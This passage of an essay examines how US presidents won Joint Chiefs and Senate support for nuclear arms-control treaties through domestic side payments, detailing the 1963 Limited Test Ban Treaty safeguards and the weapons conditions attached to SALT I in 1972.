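# Compensation deals that won military support for arms-control treaties, and what they suggest for an AI treaty

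## How a treaty is ratified and why the military's view counts

In 1963 the heads of the US armed services agreed to support a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, on four conditions. The government had to continue testing underground, keep its weapons laboratories modern, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests and improve its monitoring of Soviet testing. These "safeguards" were key to winning the Senate's approval, according to *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a 2009 study by the Congressional Research Service.

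A compensation deal is a domestic promise of spending or programs in return for support for a treaty. The foreign government is not a party to the deal, and the treaty's text need not mention it. Political scientists call the promised spending or programs a side payment. Several presidents have offered such deals to get nuclear treaties approved, and a president who signed a treaty restricting AI would need the Senate's approval under the same rules.

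### From signature to ratification

A treaty can bind the United States only after the president ratifies it, which happens later than the signing. Executive branch officials negotiate and sign the text, and the president sends it to the Senate, which decides whether to give its "advice and consent". If the Senate consents, the president can ratify the treaty by formally declaring that the country will be bound by it. Strictly speaking, the president ratifies treaties, though people often say the Senate does, and the president may still decline after a favorable vote.

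In the Senate, a treaty goes first to the Committee on Foreign Relations, which can report it to the full chamber or take no action. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), a treaty, unlike a bill, does not lapse when a Congress ends, so it can wait for many years. President Nixon signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, in 1974, but the Senate did not approve it until 1990. The committee's chairman can also use delay as leverage. The committee put off its vote on START II, a treaty cutting long-range nuclear warheads, for most of 1995 while its chairman, Jesse Helms, and the Clinton administration tried to settle a dispute about the organization of the State Department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001).

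The full Senate then votes on a "resolution of ratification", which needs two-thirds of the senators present and voting. If all 100 vote, it needs 67 votes, so 34 opponents can defeat the treaty. The Treaty of Versailles failed in March 1920 with 49 senators for it and 35 against, a majority but seven votes short of two-thirds. The senator whose vote brings the total to two-thirds is the pivotal senator, and for most presidents belongs to the other party.

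Changes to the resolution, however, need only a simple majority, so a group of senators too small to approve a treaty can still decide what conditions to attach to it.

### Which promises bind a later president

Compensation usually takes years to deliver, and the president who promised it may leave office well before then. Whether the promise still holds after that depends largely on its legal form.

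A letter or a policy statement is the weakest form of commitment. On September 10, 1963, President Kennedy wrote to the Senate's two party leaders offering "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" about the test ban, including the military's four safeguards. The letter helped win the vote but did not legally bind his successors. The government had promised to keep what it needed to resume atmospheric tests promptly, but in 1976 President Ford redefined that safeguard to require only a "basic capability" to resume them.

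The Senate can instead write the promise into the resolution of ratification. The Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022) describes several kinds of additions. A reservation changes US obligations to the other parties, an understanding clarifies how the United States interprets a term, and a declaration states the Senate's opinion. Other conditions set domestic requirements, such as having the president certify a fact or report to the Senate. The president must accept all of these additions to ratify the treaty. A promise of domestic spending does not change the treaty, so it does not need the other country's agreement.

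The wording of safeguards affects how firmly they bind later governments. When the Senate approved the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1990, it put a revised list of safeguards into a declaration. The safeguards were to be "an important ingredient" in decisions on security programs, so far as was "consistent with national interests and resources", which left later governments plenty of discretion. In 1999, during the debate on a treaty to ban all nuclear explosions, the Senate adopted an amendment turning President Clinton's safeguards into conditions that "shall be binding upon the President". Senator Joseph Biden, who presented it, pointed out that Clinton had only announced a policy, and that there was "no way for President Clinton to bind future Presidents" that way. The Senate then rejected the treaty, so the conditions never took effect.

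Even a binding condition does not guarantee funding. It binds the president, but the money comes from spending laws that both houses of Congress pass each year, and a later Congress may not provide it. Congress can also act by statute without waiting for a treaty vote. Beginning with fiscal year 1998, it used the annual defense bills to forbid spending on retiring weapons that START II would eliminate, as long as the treaty was not in force. Such a law is stronger than a president's letter, although a later Congress can repeal it.

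### Routes that avoid the two-thirds vote

Presidents make many international agreements as executive agreements, without sending them to the Senate as treaties. They make some on their own constitutional authority and others with the approval of both houses, through an ordinary law or a joint resolution, which needs only simple majorities. Under the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, however, the government could take on an obligation to reduce American armaments only by treaty or with further legislation, so the president's signature alone was not enough.

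Nixon used both permitted routes in 1972 for the two agreements known together as SALT I. That June, the State Department recommended sending the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to the Senate and the Interim Agreement, which limited offensive missiles for five years, to both houses for a joint resolution. The House passed its resolution by 330 votes to 7, according to the roll-call database Voteview (*92nd Congress > House > Vote 566*). In the Senate, Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, won an amendment by 56 to 35 (Voteview, *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*). This was less than two-thirds, but the amendment needed only a simple majority. The simple-majority route lowers the number of votes a president needs, but skeptics can still attach terms.

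Senators have also defended their role in approving treaties. When they approved several arms-control treaties in the 1990s, they declared that they would consider militarily significant limits on US forces only if these were submitted as treaties. In 1997 they made the Clinton administration submit a change to the treaty on conventional forces in Europe for a two-thirds Senate vote, although the Justice Department had concluded that approval by majorities in both houses would be lawful.

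A president can take some arms-control steps without a Senate vote. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced, without consulting the Senate, that he was withdrawing all non-strategic nuclear weapons from naval vessels and overseas deployment. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, reciprocated in early October. Acting this way spares a president from making deals to win senators' votes, but it gives the other side no legal commitment, and the next president can reverse the policy.

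### How the votes went

Most nuclear agreements with Moscow that reached a vote passed by wide margins.

| Agreement | Signed by | What it restricted | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Kennedy, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | 80–19 (1963) |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Nixon, 1972 | Defenses against long-range missiles | 88–2 (1972) |
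| SALT I Interim Agreement | Nixon, 1972 | Long-range offensive missiles | 88–2 (1972), as a joint resolution |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Nixon, 1974 | Underground tests above 150 kilotons | 98–0 (1990) |
| SALT II | Carter, 1979 | Long-range missiles and bombers | No vote |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Reagan, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 93–5 (1988) |
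| START I | G. H. W. Bush, 1991 | Long-range nuclear forces | 93–6 (1992) |
| START II | G. H. W. Bush, 1993 | Long-range nuclear warheads | 87–4 (1996) |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Clinton, 1996 | All nuclear explosions | 48–51 (1999), rejected |
| Moscow Treaty | G. W. Bush, 2002 | Deployed long-range warheads | Unanimous approval |
| New START | Obama, 2010 | Deployed long-range warheads and launchers | 71–26 (2010) |

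Published lists differ on some of these votes. The 1963 count comes from the Congressional Record (1963), the official transcript of debates, and the START I date comes from the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress* (1992). Most of the other counts appear in *The Ratification Premium*, a 2018 article by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz.

No agreement signed by a Republican president drew more than six votes against. Of the four signed by Democrats, one never came to a vote, one failed, and the other two drew 19 and 26 votes against. New START passed with only six votes to spare. Kreps and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that a dovish president can get a treaty approved but must concede more to do so. They call this extra concession a "ratification premium", and it is usually added military effort outside the treaty's limits. Eleven agreements are a small sample, and events abroad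 mattered too. For example, President Carter asked the Senate to put off SALT II after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

### The Joint Chiefs of Staff

The Joint Chiefs of Staff are the heads of the armed services, led by a chairman. They advise the president and testify about treaties before Senate committees. They cannot vote on a treaty or veto it, but they have influence because they have knowledge that most senators lack.

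Whether a treaty is safe depends on technical matters, such as how well sensors can detect a hidden test, and on what the other side intends. The president knows more about both than most senators, but they may suspect that a president who wants to cut weapons anyway would call an unsafe treaty safe. Much of the evidence is also secret. Margaret Chase Smith, a Republican from Maine, complained in the 1963 debate that secrecy had prevented the treaty's security drawbacks from being discussed as fully as its political advantages, and that the answers to her questions had been "speculative". Letters to her opposed the treaty by more than eight to one, while two national polls showed large majorities for it. She voted no, and called it a "very troubled vote".

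Public opinion seldom decides whether a treaty is ratified. Just before the vote on New START in December 2010, a Pew survey found that 83 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about the treaty.

The Chiefs can see the secret evidence, and a treaty takes weapons or tests away from the services they lead, so their support is more persuasive than that of officials who wanted the agreement from the start. Kreps and colleagues make a similar argument about "endorsers", legislators with defense expertise who tend to be more hawkish than the rest and whose approval reassures other legislators. The argument is weaker for the Chiefs, as the same article acknowledges, because presidents choose them and can often choose officers who share their views.

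Kreps and colleagues conclude that the Chiefs' backing is necessary for ratification but not always sufficient. In 1999, for example, the chairman, General Henry Shelton, testified that the Chiefs supported the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty together with its package of safeguards. The treaty still fell far short of the required two-thirds, and only 7 percent of voting Republicans supported it. The claim that the Chiefs' backing is necessary is more of a working assumption. The article examines the concessions presidents make in addition to whatever the Chiefs receive, and does not test what would happen without the Chiefs' backing. Cases that could test this would be hard to find, since a president who expects the Chiefs to object has good reason to settle with them before the vote.

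### Who receives compensation, and in what form

The armed services are the most obvious recipients of compensation. When a treaty bans a weapon or a kind of test, they ask for something to make up for the loss.

The weapons laboratories, which design and maintain nuclear warheads, worry instead that if testing stops or shrinks, their scientists may leave and new ones may not come. The safeguards of 1963 therefore called for laboratory programs that would "attract, retain, and insure the continued application" of scientific talent.

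The third group is senators who want a stronger defense. Some are endorsers, and others are undecided. The Congressional Research Service observed in 2009 that a senator might think the country would lose little by giving up tests it was unlikely to conduct, and still use the debate to obtain new defense commitments in exchange for a vote. It added that bargaining often changes votes when debate does not. One concession can satisfy all three groups, as money for a laboratory might, but satisfying one group does not guarantee the support of the others. In 1999, Clinton had the support of the Chiefs but not of the Republican senators.

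The payment itself can take several forms:

- Money, usually a budget increase spread over years, which later Congresses have to keep approving.
- A named weapon, such as a new bomber or submarine. It is easier to check than a budget total, because the government either builds it or does not.
- A standby capability, meaning facilities and staff kept ready to resume a banned activity if the treaty fails. It costs money every year and has little to show for it while the treaty holds. In 1993 Congress barred any further spending on readiness for atmospheric tests.
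- Better monitoring of the other side. This is probably the easiest form for a treaty's supporters to accept, since it also helps to catch violations.

All of these fall within permitted activity, meaning military work that the treaty doesn't restrict. Arms-control treaties usually restrict one activity or type of weapon, which leaves a good deal of room for spending elsewhere. A president could also offer a senator a favor unrelated to defense, but Kreps and colleagues think this is unlikely to work because it would look unseemly and undermine the senator's claim that the whole package is safe.

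Supporters of arms control have long disliked the weapons spending that has accompanied treaties. Senator Edmund Muskie, a Democrat from Maine, announced his vote for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on August 3, 1972, shortly after the Senate had dealt with a bill that continued the buildup of offensive weapons. Too often, he said in remarks printed in the Congressional Record (1972), such agreements had "simply accelerated the arms race in areas not covered by the formal agreement". His complaint suggests a limit on what a president can offer, because if the package grows large enough, the treaty's own supporters may decide that the agreement is no longer worth having. It does not establish that the treaties caused the spending, some of which might have gone ahead anyway.

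## The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty and the Joint Chiefs' four safeguards

The 1963 test ban fits Muskie's complaint well. The treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union keep testing underground, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff made an "aggressive" underground program a condition of their support. As late as July, four weeks before they endorsed the treaty, the Chiefs had told the secretary of defense that a treaty of this kind would put the United States at a military disadvantage.

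### The Chiefs' case against a ban

In the fall of 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing while they negotiated a permanent ban. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961. Kennedy ordered underground tests that month and atmospheric tests the following April. Restarting was hard because the government had dismantled most of its test facilities in Nevada and the Pacific after 1958. The opening pages of a history by William Ogle, a scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, describe the experience as "technically agonizing" and very expensive. That experience gave the military good reason to distrust another pause.

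Negotiators could not agree on how to police a full ban. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to send inspectors. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the United States first asked for about 20 inspections a year and later treated 8 to 10 as enough. Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6, but Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would accept no more than 3.

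In April 1963 the Chiefs argued that the United States could keep its lead in nuclear weapons technology only with "an energetic test program in all environments". By this reasoning, even a perfectly policed ban would be a mistake. Burr and Montford judge that the Chiefs' testimony against a treaty would have doomed it in the Senate. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, accepted that a treaty carried some risk but thought a world in which every country was free to test would be more dangerous.

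On July 2 Khrushchev avoided the inspection problem by proposing to ban tests everywhere except underground. Talks opened in Moscow on July 15, and the negotiators agreed on a text in ten days (Kimball and Boese, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*).

### From opposition in July to support in August

The Chiefs gave McNamara their opinion of Khrushchev's proposal on July 16, the day after the talks opened. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963), they set out six criteria for a limited ban:

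- Giving up all tests except underground ones must not weaken the United States relative to the Soviet Union, which must have no important technical lead when the treaty takes effect.
- Secret Soviet tests must not be able to change the military balance.
- American underground testing must go fast enough to ensure continued progress.
- The United States must stay ready to test in the atmosphere.
- The government must accept reasonable evidence of a banned test as a violation, and be willing to withdraw because of it.
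- Withdrawal must be simple and quick.

They saw "reasonable doubt" that the proposal could meet the first two. The United States would lose the chance to test very large weapons, of 10 to 100 megatons, and to learn how nearby nuclear explosions affected its missile silos. It would also learn less about defending against missiles and about getting its warheads through Soviet defenses. The Chiefs believed that the Soviet Union already knew more about several of these subjects, so the ban would set it back less. They also thought the Soviets could hide some tests, such as an occasional explosion of up to 20 kilotons at high altitude over a remote part of the southern hemisphere. Even if American experts spotted a violation, the government might struggle to prove it to the world or persuade friendly countries that it justified withdrawal.

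The Chiefs concluded that a limited ban would be "militarily disadvantageous", though less risky than a full one, and that the treaty would be in the national interest only if "overriding nonmilitary considerations" favored it.

By August 12, a week after the signing, the Joint Chiefs had found such considerations. Their technical assessment in the *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12* was not much more favorable than in July. They still thought that the Soviet Union was ahead in very large weapons and that the United States could not catch up under the treaty. They also thought the Soviets could probably use underground tests to erase the American lead in small battlefield weapons.

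But the criteria had changed. There were now four, and the last allowed the Chiefs to accept a treaty that failed the criteria on the military balance or cheating if it brought "adequate compensatory advantages elsewhere". The Chiefs found these advantages in foreign policy, where the treaty might deepen the split between the Soviet Union and China, slow the spread of nuclear weapons and reduce tension. They also gave more weight to the overall balance of forces, and considered the United States clearly ahead for a strategic nuclear war. They now considered secret Soviet tests "a relatively minor factor", provided the United States maintained adequate safeguards.

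The Chiefs had turned two of the July criteria for the treaty, on underground testing and readiness to test in the atmosphere, into demands on their own government. Kennedy could meet these demands, which might otherwise have become objections to the treaty, without reopening talks with Moscow.

The safeguards were only part of the reason the Chiefs supported the treaty. By their own account, the diplomatic gains outweighed the technical losses, and the safeguards made the remaining risk acceptable. They may also have supported the treaty because the administration had already signed it, and opposing it would have meant a public break with the president. The Chiefs wrote that they had deliberately set aside their earlier positions.

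The Chiefs feared "a euphoria in the West" more than any technical problem. They thought it would gradually make the United States and its allies less vigilant and less willing to pay for defense. No clause negotiated with the Soviet Union could prevent that, but a public commitment to keep testing and keep the laboratories busy might help. The Chiefs also wanted ratification to come with "evidence of a clear intent" to maintain and improve Western forces.

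### What each safeguard was for

The Chiefs listed the treaty's risks and their four safeguards separately, but it is fairly easy to match them.

The Joint Chiefs called for "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground testing to improve weapons in every area that mattered to the military. This was meant to protect the American lead in smaller weapons. The Soviet Union could test underground too, so the United States would lose that lead if its own program slowed down, whether for lack of money or because the treaty had made testing seem less respectable.

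The Joint Chiefs demanded modern laboratories to keep scientists from leaving. In July they had noted that enough underground testing could keep the laboratories active and retain key scientists. Their August safeguard added theoretical and exploratory research, so that the laboratories would have interesting work besides preparing the next test.

The third safeguard was to maintain the facilities and resources needed to start atmospheric tests "promptly". The Chiefs worried that the Soviet Union might suddenly abandon the treaty and begin a large series of tests, much as it had ended the pause in testing in 1961. The treaty let either side withdraw on 90 days' notice, which the Chiefs considered satisfactory, but that right would be little use to a country that needed a year or more to prepare its tests.

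The Chiefs wanted better monitoring to offset the risk of cheating. They expected existing methods to catch most secret tests in the atmosphere or under water, depending on their size, and thought that testing in space would be difficult and expensive. They asked for improvement "within feasible and practical limits", which is milder language than they used about underground testing. They also wanted to know more about Soviet and Chinese nuclear work than checking compliance with the treaty required.

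The Chiefs asked for protection where the treaty might hurt them, but not for more bombs or missiles. The Congressional Research Service presumes they didn't need to ask for these. In 1963 the United States was already carrying out a huge buildup that eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 Polaris submarines, and its weapons plants were straining to keep up.

### Getting the promise in writing

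Two Democratic senators, Henry Jackson and John Stennis, wanted more than a list of aims and pressed the administration to say in detail how it would carry out the safeguards. Both belonged to an Armed Services subcommittee that Stennis chaired. It had questioned officials about test-ban policy in 1962, in hearings published as *Arms Control and Disarmament*, and it examined the treaty's military implications in 1963.

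On August 23 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, and General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote separately to Richard Russell, the chairman of the full Armed Services Committee. They repeated the four safeguards but did not spell out the programs. Craig Hosmer, a Republican representative from California, complained about this in *Overcoming Risks and Disadvantages of Test Ban Treaty* (1963). He quoted the Chiefs' explanation that the criteria were "necessarily in general language" because setting specific standards would take more study. The details that Jackson and Stennis wanted apparently did not exist yet, and Hosmer thought the government should have done that work before it negotiated the treaty.

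The Senate opened its debate on September 9. That day Kennedy met Majority Leader Mike Mansfield and Minority Leader Everett Dirksen and agreed to send the Senate a letter about his plans for atomic programs, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Senate Begins Debate*. He dated the letter September 10 and released it the next day.

Kennedy's *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963) contained eight assurances, four of which covered the Chiefs' safeguards in different words. The strongest was on underground testing. Kennedy promised the necessary "equipment, facilities, personnel and funds" for the program, but it would continue only until a more comprehensive treaty became possible. On atmospheric tests, he promised "a posture of readiness" and kept the right to resume "forthwith" if the Soviet Union violated the treaty. He also promised to expand detection facilities "as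 required".

Kennedy's promise on the laboratories went further than the Chiefs had asked. Along with a vigorous program of weapons development, he promised strategic forces that could destroy any aggressor even after a surprise attack. Maintaining such forces was already his policy, but it was not one of the four safeguards.

Three of the other assurances cost nothing. At former President Eisenhower's suggestion, Kennedy confirmed that the treaty did not limit his authority to use nuclear weapons in war. He also said that the United States would act if anyone used Cuba to get around the treaty, and that signing alongside East Germany did not mean recognizing its government. The last assurance was that work on nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes would continue.

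The letter gave no number of tests, no sum of money and no date by which the country would be ready to test in the atmosphere. Kennedy could not guarantee the funds in any case, and wrote that he was confident Congress would "share and support" his policies.

The Congressional Research Service nevertheless considers the letter instrumental in winning Dirksen's support, and with it the Senate's. In a speech printed as *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, one senator cited the president's assurances that the United States would continue legal tests and stay ready to resume prohibited ones. On September 24, the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, exceeding the required two-thirds majority by 14 votes. Jackson voted for it, but Stennis and Russell voted against it.

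Safeguards could do little to win over senators who did not trust the Soviet Union to keep any agreement. Frank Lausche, an Ohio Democrat, had gone through a long list of broken Soviet promises with Secretary of State Dean Rusk. Rusk accepted the "somber story" but replied that a violation would probably be detected and would damage the Soviet Union's standing around the world. Lausche was not persuaded, and on September 19 he told the Senate that the treaty put the United States at a military disadvantage but would pass anyway, according to the Congressional Record (1963).

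### Underground testing after 1963

Nobody had settled how much the safeguards would cost. McNamara had told senators that staying ready to test would cost about $200 million. On the day of the vote, Representative Hosmer wrote to Kennedy that all four safeguards would require $1 billion in equipment and buildings, plus $250 million a year to run them. He wanted $160 million for the laboratories alone, a second underground test site, 12 aircraft to collect radioactive samples, and unmanned ships to take measurements at sea. Hosmer favored a big program, so his total is better read as what he wanted than as a forecast. He called the president's assurances a "solemn compact" with the American people. As a House member, he would vote on the safeguards' funding, though not on the treaty.

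In 1962, when both sides were catching up after the pause in testing, the United States carried out nearly a hundred nuclear tests, somewhat more than half of them underground. From 1963 to 1970 it usually carried out between 40 and 55 underground tests a year, and by the mid-1970s between 20 and 25. After the treaty, the total number of American tests per year fell to about half the 1962 figure, but underground testing stayed near its high 1962 level for several years.

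The underground tests turned out to be more useful than the Chiefs had expected. In July 1963 the Chiefs had predicted that progress would come to depend on testing weapons in combat-like conditions, and that pressure for an occasional atmospheric test would grow. But underground tests answered many of the questions. In a 1971 statement quoted by the Congressional Research Service, Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, said that testing since 1963 had produced fairly reliable knowledge of how vulnerable missiles were during launch and reentry.

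Walske also credited the tests with two of the most important American missiles of the period, the submarine-launched Poseidon and the land-based Minuteman III. Without them, he said, American systems would have been "at best" a fraction as effective against defended targets. He thought an effective missile defense would most likely also have been out of reach.

Walske was defending a program he helped to run, and he was comparing the United States with a country that had done no testing since 1963. Without the treaty, the United States would presumably have continued testing both underground and in the atmosphere, and might have developed similar missiles. His statement is good evidence that testing in the permitted environment improved the weapons. It is much weaker evidence that Kennedy's promise to the Chiefs caused the improvement, because the United States was already testing underground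 when he made it.

### The rise and end of the atmospheric standby capability

Kennedy had once doubted that anyone could do what the third safeguard required. In March 1962, explaining why he would resume atmospheric tests, he said that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing experiments that might never take place, or keep large laboratories fully alert while they waited for another country to break an agreement. In remarks that Hosmer quoted back to him, he said the government had looked into this alternative and found it "impossible of execution".

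The government tried nevertheless, and at first it largely succeeded. By 1965 it could, two months after an order, begin dropping test bombs from aircraft and launching some missile tests. It maintained and exercised this capability for several years, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Nevada Operations Office Planning Directive for Off-Continent Activities* (1970). The commission, which ran the weapons laboratories, shared the work with the Defense Department. The main base was Johnston Atoll, a small group of islands southwest of Hawaii with launch pads and buildings for assembling and checking rockets. The *Facilities and Support Requirements Plan* for the atoll's construction and supplies reached a ninth edition, in three volumes. NC-135 jets carried instruments to observe the explosions, and other aircraft were to collect samples from the clouds.

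In October 1968 the planners shifted the emphasis from bombs dropped by aircraft to high-altitude tests of missile-defense warheads, which needed more complicated instruments and more time. A year later the commission and the Defense Department decided to spend less on readiness and accept a slower start. They cited technical reasons and budget pressure.

The two agencies ended their joint exercises, reduced contractor support by about half and stopped keeping a stock of sampling rockets at their site on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. They handed operation of Johnston Atoll to the Air Force but kept the right to return. By September 1970 workers had moved the launchers from the atoll's pads into storage. The Atomic Energy Commission had disposed of most of its equipment for Pacific testing and expected to need replacements if testing resumed. The aircraft program remained active. Planners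 now expected to need five or six months to begin the first tests of new devices and 12 to 14 months to begin high-altitude tests.

The ability to resume testing within two months had lasted about four years. It ended without a treaty violation, a vote or a formal change in the safeguard, and the Defense Department itself took part in the decision. The promise had been to resume testing "promptly", which was vague enough to allow the change from two months to six.

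President Ford made the change official in January 1976 with looser wording. According to the Congressional Research Service, the change came about because underground tests had made atmospheric ones less important, resuming atmospheric tests would probably have been unpopular, and staying ready was expensive. By then some of the readiness organization was serving other purposes. That April an official warned in the memorandum *Pacific Area Programs* (1976) that programs dealing with the aftermath of nuclear tests at Bikini and Enewetak relied heavily on the Hawaii office that supported Johnston Atoll.

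The Chiefs do not seem to have minded Ford's decision much. They reported regularly on how well the government was keeping its 1963 promises, and in 1977 they rated readiness to test "adequate" for a period that included the decision. They rated underground testing and the laboratories only "marginally adequate", according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980). When Congress finally barred spending on the atmospheric capability in 1993, the legislators who settled the bill's final text agreed that the country no longer needed it.

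The third safeguard faded because its recipients came to see it as a poor use of money after underground testing, the first safeguard, succeeded. Kennedy's doubts about standby work also proved partly right. The government could keep launch pads and aircraft ready for a while, but an organization with nothing to test was an easy target for budget cuts.

### Was it a good bargain?

The case for the safeguards is that the treaty would have been unattainable without them. The Chiefs had said they would accept its risks only "if adequate safeguards are established". The Senate vote does not settle whether the safeguards were needed, because fifteen more opponents would have blocked the treaty, and there might easily have been that many if the Chiefs and Dirksen had opposed it.

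The country got something valuable in return. The United States and the Soviet Union permanently stopped testing in the atmosphere, although France continued until 1974 and China until 1980. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 government study that tentatively linked fallout from 1950s tests to higher cancer mortality in the United States, where it may have caused more than 11,000 deaths.

The administration also conceded less than the safeguards suggest, because much of the deal was a promise to continue existing work. Underground tests were already under way, and the administration wanted strong laboratories and better monitoring for its own reasons. Only the readiness to resume atmospheric testing was clearly unnecessary without a treaty, since the government could otherwise have kept testing in the atmosphere.

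The physicist Leo Szilard wrote to the *New York Herald Tribune* in 1963 that if the government carried out its vigorous underground testing program, the treaty would probably do "just the opposite" of furthering peace. Kimball and Boese later argued that the treaty did not slow the development of American or Soviet weapons but "merely drove it underground", and that Kennedy accepted this in return for the Chiefs' support. Burr and Montford likewise think the treaty helped both superpowers develop their arsenals by making underground tests routine.

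The critics are right that testing continued and produced better weapons. But the numbers don't support the stronger claim that the safeguards led to a larger testing program under the ban, at least compared with 1962. The safeguards more likely kept underground testing from shrinking after the public lost interest.

It is harder to say whether the safeguards also delayed a full ban. Kimball and Boese argue that ending visible explosions and most fallout relieved the public pressure for further agreements. That seems plausible, but the treaty would have had this effect even if Kennedy had promised the Chiefs nothing. A full ban was also not the alternative in July 1963, when Khrushchev had ruled out even one inspection. According to the Congressional Record, Senator Muskie was still urging Congress ten years later to pass a resolution in favor of a comprehensive ban.

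The safeguards were promised to get the 1963 treaty approved, but they also gave opponents of a full test ban an argument against it. In March 1977, as President Carter's administration prepared to negotiate a full ban, the Chiefs said it was essential to continue an aggressive underground program "in keeping with the safeguards" of 1963. Their main arguments were that the country needed tests to be sure its weapons still worked and that it could not verify Soviet compliance. They had held similar views before 1963, so the safeguards probably strengthened their position without creating it.

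The Joint Chiefs of Staff also remembered how the 1963 bargain had worked. In June 1978, when the administration was considering a test ban lasting only three years, they told the defense secretary that the military risks were still serious. They wrote that a new program of safeguards could offset those risks "to some extent" if it guaranteed that testing would resume afterward.

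## SALT I in 1972: new submarines, bombers and cruise missiles

In 1972, the Joint Chiefs and Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, would support the two SALT I agreements only if the United States went ahead with a new submarine, a new bomber and other weapons that the agreements allowed. The Chiefs had asked for no new weapons in return for supporting the test ban in 1963, when hundreds of American missiles were already on order, but by 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up in long-range missiles.

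### What the agreements limited and left free

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the agreements in Moscow on May 26, 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let each country defend its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each site. The treaty cut short Safeguard, an American missile defense that Laird had hoped to extend to 12 sites.

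The Interim Agreement froze launchers for five years. Neither side could start new silos for intercontinental missiles after July 1, and each accepted a ceiling on submarine missiles. The Soviet Union was allowed more of both, with 1,618 land-based missiles to the United States' 1,054, and up to 950 submarine missiles to its 710. The United States accepted this because it had more warheads and more accurate missiles, according to the OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history.

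The agreement did not restrict those American advantages. It set no limit on MIRVs, the multiple warheads that let one missile hit several targets. It did not count bombers, in which the United States had a large lead, or cruise missiles, which are small pilotless jets that carry a warhead. Both countries could also improve their missiles and replace old submarines with new ones. In early 1973 Nixon asked Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, whether the agreement was keeping the military from doing anything it should. Moorer said no, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*.

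### How the Pentagon shaped the terms

The Pentagon's influence over the terms makes Moorer's answer less surprising. Laird and the Chiefs helped shape what the American side could offer, though Laird did not negotiate with the Soviet delegation. *Melvin Laird and the Foundation of the Post-Vietnam Military, 1969–1973* (Hunt 2015) describes a long campaign of memos and meetings. In the summer of 1971, for example, Laird and the Chiefs objected to instructions that would have ruled out missile defenses based on future technology, and Nixon gave way. At a White House meeting that August, Laird's deputy, David Packard, said the United States should not give up MIRVs "under any conditions".

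At the end of October, Laird wrote to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, that the best answer to the Soviet buildup might be to include substantial money for a new missile submarine in the next budget. The Navy called the project the Undersea Long-Range Missile System, or ULMS, and the Pentagon renamed it Trident in May 1972.

Kissinger saw that the choice of submarine would affect the American position in the talks. If the Navy quickly built more of its existing submarines, the United States would want to keep submarines out of the agreement and try to match the Soviet fleet. If the Navy waited for Trident, which could not be ready before 1978, the United States would want to freeze the Soviet fleet in the meantime. The Pentagon preferred Trident, so a five-year freeze suited the Navy's plans. It would have spent most of those years developing the new submarine anyway.

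In January 1972 Laird proposed a five-year agreement that would let either side replace old launchers with new ones on submarines. Kissinger later called the proposal "ingenious". He gave its submarine provisions to the Soviet ambassador in March, and in April Brezhnev accepted a five-year term and a ceiling on submarine missiles.

Before the summit, Nixon wanted to be sure that a limit on submarine missiles would not make "ULMS and all the rest go out the window", according to the transcript in the State Department's *Conversation Among President Nixon, the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. Kissinger answered that the program would survive but that the Navy would have a harder time, because it would have to coordinate building new boats with retiring old ones. "We must have an agreement that preserves the ULMS," he said, and Laird agreed. Nixon was also considering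 how to present the agreement to the country. He said people would "nitpick" it, and he did not want to face the charge that "we got took".

The Chiefs still disliked the final numbers. On May 25, the day before the signing, Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, spent hours getting them to agree on a statement. They would not say they "concurred", because they would then have had to justify the agreement to Congress. They offered to "acquiesce", but Haig thought that too weak. They finally said they were "in accord", provided the government sped up its offensive programs and improved its existing weapons.

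So before Nixon signed anything, the Chiefs had said what they wanted in return for their support. They had leverage because negotiators were still settling the details in Moscow and Nixon needed the Chiefs' support in the Senate.

### The conditions Laird and Moorer attached

On June 6 Laird told reporters that he could not support the agreements if Congress refused to fund the new submarine and other offensive weapons. He made a similar case to senators in that summer's hearings, telling them that "peace cannot be bought cheaply". Michael Krepon, a longtime arms-control analyst, recalls the line in Arms Control Wonk's *SALT's Rise and Fall* (2012) and writes that Laird and Moorer both made their support depend on money for new strategic weapons.

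The conditions ranged from huge programs already under way to one that barely existed:

- Trident, a larger submarine with a longer-range missile. The January budget already included money for a faster schedule, with the first boat due in 1978.
- The B-1, a bomber to replace the aging B-52. It was also in development before the summit.
- A nuclear-armed cruise missile for submarines. Laird asked for $20 million in June to start the program.
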